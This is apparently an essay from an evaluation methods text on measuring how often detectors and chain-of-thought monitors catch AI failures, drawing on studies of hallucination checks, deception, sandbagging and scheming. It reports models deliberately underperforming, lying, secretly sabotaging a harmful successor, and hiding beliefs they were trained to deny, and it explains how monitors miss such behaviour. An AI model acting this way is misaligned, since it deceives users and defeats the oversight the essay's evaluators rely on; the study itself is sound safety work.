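An evaluator who reads runs at random will mostly read runs with nothing wrong. The evaluator can instead sample more heavily from runs that seem more likely to contain a failure, as long as the calculation weights each group properly. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, did this for a system that checks medical answers claim by claim. The detector was a language model that compared each claim with passages from the guidelines and marked it as supported, refuted or unverifiable. In a manual audit of all 606 refuted claims, 284 (47%) were true errors.

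To look for errors among the accepted claims, a second model first re-judged a sample of 300 and disputed 11 of them. A doctor who could not see either model's verdict then read all 11 disputed claims and a random 89 of the other 289. Of the disputed claims, 3 were wrong, and of the others 2. Pooling these would give an error rate of 5%, but disputed claims made up 11% of what the doctor read and under 4% of the sample. Weighting each group by its share of the sample gives

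**(289 ÷ 300) × (2 ÷ 89) + (11 ÷ 300) × (3 ÷ 11) = 3.2%**

with an interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. Masimov and colleagues say that pooling would overstate the rate roughly threefold, but on these counts it overstates it about 1.6 times.

The 3.2% that they call a miss rate is the share of accepted claims that are wrong, not the share of wrong claims that the detector accepts. Applied to all 14,274 accepted claims, it gives about 452 errors, with a range of 95 to 963. The detector caught 284 errors, so its estimated TPR is about 39%, with a range of 23% to 75%. This estimate is rough because the auditors compared the flagged claims with the guideline text, while the doctor judged the accepted ones for clinical correctness.

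The paper's recall figures leave out errors that the detector never flagged. The denominator is 59 distinct errors, each flagged by at least one of four versions of the detector in at least one of three runs. All the versions and runs together therefore catch all 59, and the paper notes that its audit covered only questions with a flag. A single run of one version caught only 36–41% of the 59, and counting errors that no version found would lower that share.

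The second model helped the doctor decide where to look, but it would have been a poor replacement for the doctor. It disputed 3.7% of the accepted claims, close to the doctor's 3.2%, but 8 of its 11 disputes were wrong. It also repeated many of the first model's mistakes, refuting 113 of the 235 claims that the first model had refuted even though they agreed with the guidelines. Both models had the same prompt and retrieved passages, and the second had also written the answers, which made it a less independent check.

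### A gate that flagged nothing

Reading unflagged runs can show that a detector misses failures, but finding out why requires examining how the detector works. Zhang, Wang and Lei did both in *Catching One in Five* (2026), for a food and drink ordering agent that their company, Lumivate, runs for brands in South-East Asia. A program played the customer of a Singapore coffee brand in randomly assembled conversations, called rounds, of five to nine turns each. An automatic gate then decided whether each round passed.

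The gate failed none of the 100 rounds in one batch. Human review of the same rounds confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate therefore caught 0 of 23, which puts the upper limit on its catch rate at about 14%.

The review reports these defects but not how many of the 100 rounds had one, so π for those rounds remains unknown. The paper also lists 0 of 100 rounds as a recall, with an upper limit of 3.7%, but that figure is the flag rate across all 100 rounds.

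In a smaller batch, the reviewers instead counted recurring patterns of bad behaviour and credited the gate with catching 2 of 9 (22%, interval 6–55%). The two batches overlap, and the gate did not mark any round in the larger one as failed, so those two catches probably came from a separate log of the judge's low scores. The "one in five" in the title is about 18%, pooled over patterns from several batches, and Zhang and colleagues use it only as an order of magnitude.

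A gate can miss every defect because its judge does not detect them, or because the gate does not use what the judge reports. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues compared the judge's raw output with the gate's verdict on 220 rounds. The judge, a language model, scores each round on customer intent, brand voice and personalization, and can add a written note about a suspected bug. It wrote a note on 125 rounds (57%), and the gate passed all of them because its code fails a round only if the agent crashes, returns no answer or breaks a fixed assertion. The code never reads the judge's scores or notes.

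An earlier set of 381 rounds showed the same pattern. The gate failed 121 of them, always because the agent had returned nothing. It passed all 144 rounds in which the agent answered and the judge wrote a note about quality.

The judge's scoring categories would have caused trouble even if the connection had worked. By a keyword count, 114 of the 125 notes described problems with the cart or confirming an order. The judge had no category for these problems, and it scored 113 of those notes under brand voice. Half of the 30 recurring patterns that people confirmed concerned matters the judge had no score for, such as safety or keeping track of the order.

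The gate's TPR is the share of failures that the judge notes, multiplied by the share of those notes that change the verdict. The second share was zero, so the TPR would have been zero even if the judge had noted more failures. No formula can recover the failure rate from a flag rate of zero.

The first share is still unknown. Zhang and colleagues write that the judge makes the right observation on most defective rounds, but they did not match its notes with human labels round by round. Two people read a separate sample of 80 rounds without seeing the judge's output. One marked a defect in 15 rounds and the other in 9, and together they marked 16 different rounds (20%). If those 80 rounds are typical, many of the judge's notes must be false alarms or concern things that the readers did not count as defects. Researchers could estimate the judge's own TPR and FPR by reading a random sample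 of rounds with notes and another of rounds without.

How well the judge does also depends on the mix of conversations. It did best on defects visible in a single turn, such as a reply in the wrong language, and worst on those that require comparing turns. In one conversation, the customer asks for the total for a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and strength, and then says to confirm the order. The judge has to go back three turns to check whether the agent confirmed the right thing. The test program deliberately produced many conversations of this kind, so judges and gates might do better on conversations with ordinary customers.

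### Errors in the reference labels

A reader who sees the detector's verdict is no longer an independent check on it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, some of whom saw labels suggested by a language model and adopted many of them. For some labels, the model's F1 was up to 0.56 higher when measured against these annotators' labels than against labels from people who saw no suggestions. *WhoSaidIt* avoids this influence by revealing the model's label only after the annotator has recorded one. Evaluators can also shuffle flagged and unflagged runs together before anyone reads them.

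*One note in three* (2026), an audit of medical notes written by AI, had a language model look for errors and two raters check a sample of its findings. The raters rejected only one item in 46, but the paper says they may simply have gone along with the flags. It also cites a software vendor's preprint in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. These percentages alone don't show whether the clinicians overlooked many errors or the reviewer raised many false alarms.

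Careful readers who work alone still disagree. The two people who read the 80 ordering rounds gave the same answer on 72 of them, with a kappa of 0.61. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reader had found a real defect that the other had missed. One reader marked 15 rounds as defective and the other marked 9, with 8 in common. If they missed defects independently, this implies about 17 defective rounds (15 × 9 ÷ 8), one more than the 16 they marked between them. But a defect that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the other, so the true number could well be higher.

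Readers can also disagree because the question is hard to answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), two readers judged whether a model's written reasoning cited a particular factor in its decision, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.74. Labels that require judging what the model intended are even harder to assign.

Readers sometimes report failures that are not there. These errors distort the estimated TPR most among unflagged runs, where real failures are scarce. If readers wrongly mark 1% of harmless runs as failures, about one of the three failures in the sample of 120 would be false. Removing it would raise the estimated TPR from 56% to 65%. Having a second person check those three runs is therefore one of the easiest improvements an evaluator can make.

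Zhang and colleagues argue that errors in the human labels can't have created the gap between the gate and their reviewers. That is true of defects the reviewers missed, but not of any they reported by mistake. In another batch, a second check designed to refute each finding confirmed 85 of 147 suspected defects and rejected 22. The labels for the batch of 100 rounds came from only one analyst. Still, the gate caught nothing in that batch, so its TPR there is zero if at least one of the 23 defects is real.

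Audits that sample by group need care for the same reason as the doctor's 100 claims. Feng and colleagues tested their detector, which finds admissions by searching for a fixed list of phrases, against a person's labels of outputs from seven groups. The detector agreed with the person on 80 of 97 outputs, but this 82% is not an estimate for all outputs because it does not weight the groups by size. The detector never reported an admission where the person saw none, so its errors were missed admissions that used phrases not on its list.

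If the failure being measured is not admitting a wrong answer, each admission the detector misses is a false alarm and makes the model look less candid than it is. Feng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model eight times. By the detector's count, the trained models admitted between 5.6% and 62.8% of their wrong answers. After calibration against blind readings, the range was 17.3% to 100%.

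Errors that readers share with the detector are the hardest to correct. Suppose the readers of the 1,000 runs recognise only three-quarters of the failures, whether or not the detector flagged them. The 30 confirmed hits then represent 40 actual failures, and the 24 estimated misses represent 32. The TPR is still 56% (40 of 72), but π rises to 7.2%. Now suppose the readers recognise every flagged failure but only half of the unflagged ones, because failures that escape the detector are also hard for people to see. The 24 misses then represent 48, and the true TPR is 38% (30 of 78) rather than the measured 56%. The readers' labels are identical in both cases, so distinguishing the two requires a different kind of label for some of the same runs, such as an outcome check or a planted fault.

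## Failures defined by intent or belief

The reference label for strategic deception or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) depends on what the model believed and intended, and the text may show neither. People who disagree about an ordering conversation can usually settle it by checking the cart, but no comparable check exists for these failures. Suppose a model tells a user that a backup has finished when it hasn't. This is a lie if the model knew the backup had failed and wanted the user to stop asking, but a mistake if it misread the log.

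If someone labels a model's honest mistake as a lie, a lie detector is right not to flag it, but the evaluator will record a miss.

### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to accomplish something. This definition excludes honest errors and other false statements not meant to mislead.

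The definition of strategic deception also excludes reflexes. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without any idea of what its owner believes, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the dog. A harder case is a model that summarises loan applications, whose training rewarded bias against certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned the concealment, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, and are unsure whether a detector of strategic deception should flag this model.

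Researchers can look for evidence of intent or belief by changing what a model has reason to believe and checking whether its statements change to match. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) also advises evaluators to vary incentives and oversight. These comparisons show how a model tends to behave over many runs, but labelling any single run as intentional is still an inference.

In role-play, it can also be unclear whether a model is lying or writing fiction. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model is a secret-service agent guarding documents under the White House. After a breach, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assures him that it is, and narrates its own posture and expression between the lines of dialogue. MASK would score this as dishonest, though a novelist who wrote the same scene would not be lying. When Smith and colleagues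 asked models whether they would expect such prompts in deployment, all but one rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than real developers' prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the question itself may have prompted the models' doubt.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. Evaluators often ask a question in a neutral setting and treat a contradictory answer elsewhere as a lie, which assumes the model's belief is the same in both settings. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another developer's model. It kept claiming to be Qwen until they presented convincing evidence at length or used prompts resembling jailbreaks. When the prompt said to *pretend* to be Qwen, telling the model to stop role-playing was enough to end the claim. They conclude that the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was sincere.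 The difference between the two results supports this conclusion, although a model determined to lie would also keep up the claim under questioning.

### A wrong answer and a confession

One of their case studies concerns a labelling rule that looks objective. In an early version of the Harm Pressure dataset, the user asks a multiple-choice question about dangerous biology, says that a correct answer will help to create a bioweapon and a wrong one will make the project fail, and asks for only a single letter. The rule labels a wrong answer as deceptive if the model answers the same question correctly without the added pressure.

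Gemma 3 27B chose the wrong letter on a multiple-choice question about how someone had probably modified a virus. It then wrote that its response followed the instruction to give only a letter and was also a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's goal. It often did this on such questions. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to disclose the attempt. Smith and colleagues think the wrong letter was a compromise between Gemma's training, which pushed it to refuse, and the prompt, which pushed it to answer with a letter.

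The rule still counts this run as a positive, so a detector of hidden intent that does not flag it would be scored as missing it, although Gemma hid very little. But a detector of known falsehoods should flag the letter. Which detector is right depends on how the failure is defined, so the evaluator has to define it before labelling anything.

The case is limited because Gemma may have meant to deceive but been unable to hold back the disclaimer, a possibility Smith and colleagues raise. Other models may also interpret the prompt differently, and the dataset's makers have since made it less heavy-handed.

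### Underperforming on purpose

A wrong answer is sandbagging only if the model could have given the right one, and *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that this capability might be unknown. Its experiment compares overall scores instead of labelling individual answers. The model gets harmless data-analysis questions with a note presenting them as a test of whether it could falsify research. The experimenters then train it on synthetic documents that make the note more believable, and check whether its scores fall. A fall would show that the model tends to underperform when it believes it is taking a dangerous-capability test, but not which wrong answers were deliberate.

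Clinical psychologists use forced-choice tests to detect people who feign impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers scores about as well as chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them. With 100 four-option questions, guessing gives 16 or fewer correct answers only about 2% of the time. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models told to underperform, and found that they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. If the right answers are spread evenly over the positions, such a model scores near chance, like one that knows nothing. A very low score is therefore good evidence of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but a chance score isn't evidence against it.

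*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) instead looks for a statistical signature in a series of test scores, but it uses a simplified mathematical model of the agent.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers trained models to underperform unless the prompt contained a trigger such as a password. A model qualified only if the password reliably raised its score by at least 10 percentage points on some task without helping it do the task. This test shows that the model is withholding an ability but doesn't establish a motive, and the paper calls such conditional underperformance an imperfect proxy for strategic underperformance.

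A test with good labels can still mislead if the labels coincide with some other feature of the data. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, report a sandbagging detector that caught 89% of cases in a test that mixed several models. The detector had learned to recognise models, and it caught only 2% (interval 0–8%) when they controlled for which model had written the text. A language-model monitor in the same study tended to treat wrong answers as suspicious, so it confused incompetence with deceit.

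### How wrong labels change the measured rates

Suppose an evaluator has 100 runs labelled deceptive, but 30 of them are really mistakes, role-play or changed beliefs. A perfect detector flags only the 70 that are deceptive. Its true-positive rate is 100%, but the evaluator calculates 70 ÷ 100 = 70% and concludes that the detector misses 30% of deceptive runs.

More generally, let m be the share of labelled positives that are wrong. The detector flags the genuine ones at its TPR and the wrong ones at its FPR, provided it treats them like other runs without the failure. So

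**measured TPR = (1 − m) × TPR + m × FPR = TPR − m × J**

where J is Youden's J. The better the detector, the more it loses to bad labels:

| Wrong labels among the positives (m) | Perfect detector | TPR 80%, FPR 2% | Detector that recognises the test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 72% | 100% |
| 30% | 70% | 57% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 100% |

The detector in the last column flags any run whose prompt resembles those that researchers use to elicit lies, whether or not the model deceives. Every labelled positive has such a prompt, so the detector flags them all, and the wrong labels make it look better than the perfect detector. It would also flag honest answers to the same prompts, which would reveal the problem, but many test sets contain few such answers.

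If the evaluator doesn't know m, the measured TPR is a lower limit on the true TPR for any detector with a positive J. A measured TPR of 57% with an FPR of 2% could mean a true TPR of 57% with no wrong positive labels, or 100% with 44% of the positive labels wrong. Wrong positive labels also inflate the estimated failure rate. If the 100 labelled positives came from 400 runs and only 70 are real failures, π appears to be 25% when it is really 17.5%.

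Lies can also end up among the negatives. In another MASK scenario, a visitor asks whether the staff of a church know about any rodents. The model admits that they do, and the answer counts as honest because the labelling rule checks only that fact. But the model also made up reassuring details, such as the rodents staying completely away from the sanctuary. A detector that correctly flags this answer is therefore scored as raising a false alarm.

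In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings and labelled lies by comparing a model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with fuller information, about 25% changed, which gives some idea of how often such labels are wrong. The figure was 46% for self-sycophancy, where a model judges a text differently because the prompt presents it as the model's own. In the sycophancy settings, a hint about the user's opinion sometimes changed an answer at random, in either direction, but the original rule treated every change towards the user's opinion as a lie.

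The 25% isn't an estimate of m, because it may include changes in both directions and GPT-5 also makes mistakes. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten sycophancy examples, but on only six of ten examples from a category of games. Hopkins and colleagues write that they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem and find each useful but insufficient. One is to drop intent from the definition and label any statement that the model believes to be false. Such statements are easier to elicit than deception, but they object that the definition still depends on belief, so role-play and changed beliefs cause the same problems.

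The best reply is to specify whose belief counts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) use the default assistant's answers as the standard. They asked each question five times under a plain "helpful assistant" prompt and kept only questions that the model answered correctly. If the model then contradicts those answers while playing a flat-earther or a medieval physician, they count it as a lie because the user receives the same false content whatever the reason. Anyone can check this label, but it treats false statements made in role-play as lies. It also misses deception by omission, which doesn't require saying anything false.

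With these labels, von Klinski and colleagues could show that some detectors do fail to catch lies, so doubtful labels can't explain every miss. They used AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random honest answer above a random lie, where guessing scores 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, one earlier probe scored 0.90 when the honest answers came after the assistant prompt and the lies after a persona prompt, but 0.33 when both came after the same persona prompt. A new probe, trained partly on cases where the instructions demanded a wrong answer, scored 0.98 in both tests.

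Evaluators can also take labels from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, few people will dispute the label. But the method labels deception as honest if the model doesn't write it down. A detector that recognises only written scheming would therefore get a perfect score, and might fail on a model that plans silently. However, current models struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down, and Smith and colleagues accept such labels as sound for now. The labels are more trustworthy as evidence of deception than of honesty, because both honest and deceptive models could produce an innocent-looking trace.

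A third approach trains a model to hold a known belief and lie about it. Smith and colleagues object that training shapes what a model does, and that checking whether it also instils the belief is as hard as checking what any other model believes. If the training also teaches the model to deny the belief, asking the model no longer helps.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, look for evidence of a model's belief in its behaviour. At the UK's AI Security Institute, they trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief or policy and deny it when asked. One model believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues discarded runs whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, and tested some of the models on tasks unlike those in training. The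 gender models built on Qwen 3.6 27B behaved as the belief implies in 78% of cases on these tasks, and those built on Qwen 3.5 27B did so in 60%. The models trained to sandbag in mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

On these lies, two activation probes and a classifier based on answers to unrelated questions had median balanced accuracies (the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR) of 0.50 to 0.65. The same detectors had scored 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested. A language-model judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the labels came from that same reasoning. Cooney and colleagues warn that some labels may still be wrong, so even a perfect detector might not reach 100%. But wrong labels probably don't explain the whole drop, because if every run labelled honest was honest, a perfect detector would score 0.65 only if 70%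 of the labelled lies were not lies.

Evaluators could also study real agents at work, since an agent's actions can contradict its words. Smith and colleagues reply that natural settings allow even more explanations for suspicious behaviour, and that today's models may not deceive strategically there at all. The best answer to this objection, which they also supply, is to define a concrete act as the failure, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes, and label it with an outcome check. This is a narrower failure than deception.

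Finally, a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but say that nobody can currently test it because researchers lack labelled strategic lies. The evidence from simpler lies is discouraging. When Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other types. They suspect that bad labels contributed, because some of the "lies" may have been reflexes or changed beliefs.

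It may be possible to test a lie detector without labelling any lies. Smith and colleagues suggest using games in which lying helps a player win. Two equally good players should each win half the time, so if one is given the detector and starts to win more often, that player is getting useful information from it. The detector would have to help across several games, because in a game like Werewolf it could learn to identify werewolves instead of lies. Current models may also lie too poorly without written notes to make the games a hard test.

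### Covert action and open objection

A label can also be accurate but measure something other than what the evaluator wants to measure. A 2026 forum post describes an example from a study of scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues a goal that its developers don't want. The experimenters gave models a goal, such as defending a network, and let them discover a plan that would threaten the goal, cause harm, or do both. In one condition, the model kept its job, but a harmful successor was about to go into service beside it.

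The standard detector in such studies looks for covert action, such as secretly sabotaging the successor. The experimenters added a classifier that sorted each run into covert action, open objection or no response, and applied it to 1,005 runs of six models. The results for the harmful-successor condition were as follows:

| Model | Runs | Covert action, by the detector | Any response, by the classifier |
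|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60 | 12% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39 | 25% | 87% |
| Minimax-M3 | 33 | 0% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 38 | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 92% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 100% | 91% |

Opus responded in every run. In 88% of them it did so openly, for example by writing its concern into its report and recommending against deployment. It acted covertly in about 12% of runs, so the detector's figure of 12% was correct for covert action. Misreading that figure as the rate of any response made Opus look indifferent to the harm. If the detector is used to measure any response, its TPR is 12% for Opus and about 100% for Gemini, which nearly always acted in secret. The experimenters had almost dropped Minimax from the study because they thought it did nothing.

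The evidence that the classifier is accurate is weaker than the number of runs suggests. The experimenters checked it against 35 transcripts labelled by one person, and it agreed on all of them. Only nine of these were open objections, so the share of open objections it recognises could be as low as 70%, the lower end of the Wilson interval. With only one labeller, we also can't tell how often careful readers would disagree about what counts as an objection. Even so, a moderate error rate couldn't explain the gap between Opus's 12% and 100%.

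### False alarms from an empty file

Earlier in the same project, a detector reported scheming that had not happened. The experimenters compared how often a model took a forbidden action when it believed it was deployed and when it believed it was being evaluated. OpenAI's o1 showed a difference of 40 percentage points, by far the largest in the project, and the experimenters nearly reran the experiment to confirm it.

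The cause, found by reading the transcripts, was that some scenarios began with an output file containing an empty list. On its first turn the model only read files, but the scoring program counted the required items as missing from the list and recorded a covert violation. One such turn flagged the whole run, whatever the model did later. Of 712 affected runs, 676 (95%) were false alarms, and o1's difference fell to zero after the correction.

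False alarms that were equally common in both conditions would have cancelled out in the comparison. The detector flagged nearly every run in which the model read a file before writing one, so o1 presumably read before writing more often in one condition than in the other. A colleague found a similar fault in a scenario about ranking emails, where the scorer gave every model a scheming rate of 100% because it counted any change to the order as covert, even changes made openly.

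## Failures that might have happened without the trigger

Some tests add a cue to the prompt, such as a suggested wrong answer, and count it as a failure if the model gives in to the cue. Even with a complete trace, an evaluator often can't tell whether the cue caused the answer, because the model might have given the same answer without it.

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind with 150 five-option medical questions. They added a sentence that endorsed a wrong option with apparent authority, for instance by claiming that most colleagues believed A was correct. A second language model, acting as the monitor, then read the first model's written reasoning and judged whether this cue had influenced the answer.

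A planted calculator fault produces a specific wrong number that a model would rarely reach by itself. But a model that doesn't know the answer to a five-option question may well pick A even without a cue pointing to it. If the model picks A after reading the cue and the monitor flags nothing, the monitor may have missed the cue's influence, or the cue may not have influenced the answer.

### Why no one can label a single run

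This uncertainty remains even when the reasoning looks suspicious. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one run, the good cause required an estimate of no more than 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started with 54 million, then lowered its estimate to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, while writing that its estimate was honest however the question was framed.

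The model's falling estimate looks like motivated reasoning, but it could also be the kind of revision a careful estimator makes. The threshold in this test is the model's median estimate without the bet, so about half of its answers would land on the favorable side even if no bet were offered. Betley and colleagues therefore measure bias only across many runs, and say they can't determine whether any particular run was biased.

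A model's answers vary from run to run, so running the question again without the cue shows one answer the model can give without it, not what the first run would have produced. Reusing the same random seed doesn't guarantee that the second run will show this either, as Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Be Monitored*.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) nevertheless labels individual cases as shifts in behaviour, and calculates the TPR as the share of those shifts that the monitor flags. This is simpler, but if a shift only means that the answer changed, some shifts will be chance variation, and they will be counted as misses when the monitor correctly does not flag them.

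### The attributable share

An evaluator can work out how many answers the cue must have caused, though not which ones, by running the same question many times with and without the cue. Let p₁ be the share of cued runs that end in the target answer (the one the cue points to), and p₀ the share of uncued runs that do.

Suppose p₁ is 60% and p₀ is 20%. Out of 100 cued runs, 60 give the target answer. If 20 of them would have done so without the cue, the cue caused the other 40, which is two-thirds of the 60. This fraction is the attributable share:

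**R = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁**

The true share can be higher than R but not lower. A cue might also steer the model away from a target answer it would otherwise have given, perhaps because the suggestion looks like a trick. If that happened in 5 of the 100 runs, only 15 of the 60 target answers would have appeared without the cue, and the cue would have caused the other 45.

Now suppose the monitor flags 30 of the 60 target answers, a share f of 50%. The 60 include answers that the model would have given without the cue, so f isn't the TPR for answers that the cue caused, which Fu and colleagues call causal recall.

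A group at OpenAI proposed a way to adjust for this in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). Their measure, the minimal-criterion TPR, divides f by R and caps the result at 1:

**minimal-criterion TPR = min(1, f ÷ R)**

In the example it is 50% ÷ 67%, or 75%. The measure is lenient toward the monitor. The cue caused at least 40 of the 60 answers, so a monitor that flags any 40 of them gets a perfect score, even if the cue didn't cause some of the ones it flagged.

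### The range that the data allow

Fu and colleagues prove that the minimal-criterion TPR is the highest causal recall consistent with the data, and they also derive the lowest. In the example, the cue caused 40 answers, the model would have given another 20 anyway, and the monitor flagged 30 of these 60. Recall is highest if the cue caused all 30 flagged answers, which gives 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. It is lowest if the monitor flagged all 20 answers that the model would have given anyway, which leaves 10 flags for the caused answers and gives 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.

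For the general case, let s be the true share of target answers that the cue caused. The observed flag rate is a weighted average of two rates:

**f = s × causal recall + (1 − s) × flag rate on the other target answers**

The recall is highest if the monitor flags none of the other answers, which gives f ÷ s. It is lowest if the monitor flags all of them, which gives 1 − (1 − f) ÷ s. Nobody knows s, but it is at least R, and the range is widest when s equals R. Causal recall therefore lies between

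**max(0, (f + R − 1) ÷ R) and min(1, f ÷ R)**

If the cue had caused 45 answers instead of 40, the recall would be between 33% and 67%, inside the first range. The proof assumes that the cued and uncued runs use the same model, settings and monitor, and differ only in the cue. Every value in the range fits the data, so tighter bounds would need further assumptions. Fu and colleagues report that Guan, Xie and Baker derive equivalent bounds in a research note that OpenAI released on October 20, 2026.

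The range depends heavily on how often the model gives the target answer by itself. With 60 target answers in 100 cued runs, the possible values are:

| Target answers without the cue (p₀) | Minimum caused answers | Recall if the monitor flags 30 of 60 | Recall if it flags 48 of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 50 | 40–60% | 76–96% |
| 20% | 40 | 25–75% | 70–100% |
| 30% | 30 | 0–100% | 60–100% |
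| 40% | 20 | 0–100% | 40–100% |

When p₀ is zero, the cue caused every target answer, so the bounds are equal and the evaluator can label individual runs. When p₀ is 30%, a monitor that flags half of the target answers gets a perfect minimal-criterion TPR, although its recall could be anything. More runs would make the estimates of the three rates more precise, but wouldn't narrow the range between the bounds.

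The best remedy is to choose a cue that points to an answer the model almost never gives without it. If a model usually answers Lewis-Lim and colleagues' medical questions correctly, the wrong options should work well as target answers. But confirming that p₀ is near zero takes many uncued runs. If the target answer never appears in 30 of them, p₀ could still be as high as about 10% by the rule of three, so the recall in the first example could be between 40% and 60%.

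The observed rate f always lies inside the range. If the monitor flags answers the cue caused at least as often as the others, the recall can't be below f, and the example's range shrinks from 25–75% to 50–75%. This assumption is reasonable for a monitor that responds to real evidence of influence, but it could fail if a model readily mentions the cue when it would have given the same answer anyway and leaves it out when the cue changed its answer.

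### Training that moved the bounds apart

Fu and colleagues used both bounds to check whether training can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. They trained three models in three ways to describe the cue's role in their reasoning, and tested each with three monitors. For each combination, they calculated an upper and a lower score from 0 to 100 by multiplying the corresponding bound by the monitor's specificity. Specificity here is the share of cued runs without the target answer that the monitor does not flag.

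One of their examples shows what the training changed. A model plays a product manager whose app claims to protect privacy but collects users' data, and the cue is a warning that downloads may suffer if the app's description doesn't highlight privacy. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B wrote that it must refuse to deceive anyone for downloads, then promoted the app's privacy anyway. Of the monitors' 12 judgements on this run, 1 was positive. After each kind of training, the reasoning connected the answer to the pressure for downloads, and all the judgements were positive. The trained models' reasoning is clearer, but the first run might not have been a miss, since the model could have promoted privacy without the cue.

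Averaged over 12 tasks, the upper score rose in all 27 combinations of model, training method and monitor, and the lower score rose in 26. Results on individual tasks were less consistent. On logic questions with a suggested answer, one training method for Qwen3.5-4B raised the upper score by 12.45 points but reduced the lower score by 6.22, so an evaluator who had only the upper score would have reported a clear improvement.

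The scores can move apart even if the monitor flags the same share of target answers. Suppose p₀ in the table above rises from 10% to 20% while the monitor still flags 30 of 60. The upper bound rises from 60% to 75%, and the lower bound falls from 40% to 25%. The model now gives the target answer more often without the cue, so the same flags are weaker evidence about the cue.

A rise in both the lower and upper scores doesn't prove an improvement either. Reinforcement learning moved Qwen3.5-9B's range with the monitor gpt-oss-120b from 68.3–73.5 to 68.4–74.3, but the true value could have gone up or down by several points. The evidence is much stronger when the new lower score exceeds the old upper one, as when Mistral Small 3.2 went from 36.6–45.8 to 61.6–76.3 with the same monitor and method.

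By this stricter test, 14 of the 27 published averages improved, some by a small fraction of a point. Each is an average of recall multiplied by specificity, so recall itself may not have improved. Fu and colleagues also ran each question only eight times per condition, so part of each change may be noise.

### Questions on which the cue has no effect

If p₁ is no higher than p₀, R is zero or negative, and there is no evidence in the data that the cue caused any answers. A monitor that flags nothing may then be right, so evaluators leave such questions out. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) and *OwlSight* (2026) keep every question with a positive estimated effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) drops cases where the cue changed behaviour meaningfully in fewer than 5% of instances.

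Questions where the cue has a tiny effect are also a problem. If the cue raises the target-answer rate from 30% to 31%, R is about 3%, and a monitor that flags one target answer in 31 gets a perfect minimal-criterion TPR. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) notes, when discussing how large an effect to require, that sampling noise also obscures effects this small.

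Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that this noise had distorted some of OpenAI's own results. Their evaluation runs each question 30 times with the cue and 30 times without it. Even if the cue does nothing, the estimated effect is positive about half the time. The question is then scored as though the cue had caused some of the answers, so a monitor that correctly flags nothing gets zero for it.

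In a test of sandbagging, the monitor's score seemed to fall late in a model's training. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging and was making ordinary mistakes, so the monitor had no influence from the cue to report. The cue's average effect had been fading towards zero, and many of the wrong answers on low-effect questions were not the ones the cue suggested. Without this evidence, the lower score could have suggested that the model had learned to hide its reasons.

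### Selecting and scoring on different runs

A stricter rule keeps a question only if its estimated effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error. This removes most of the false effects but exaggerates the effects that remain.

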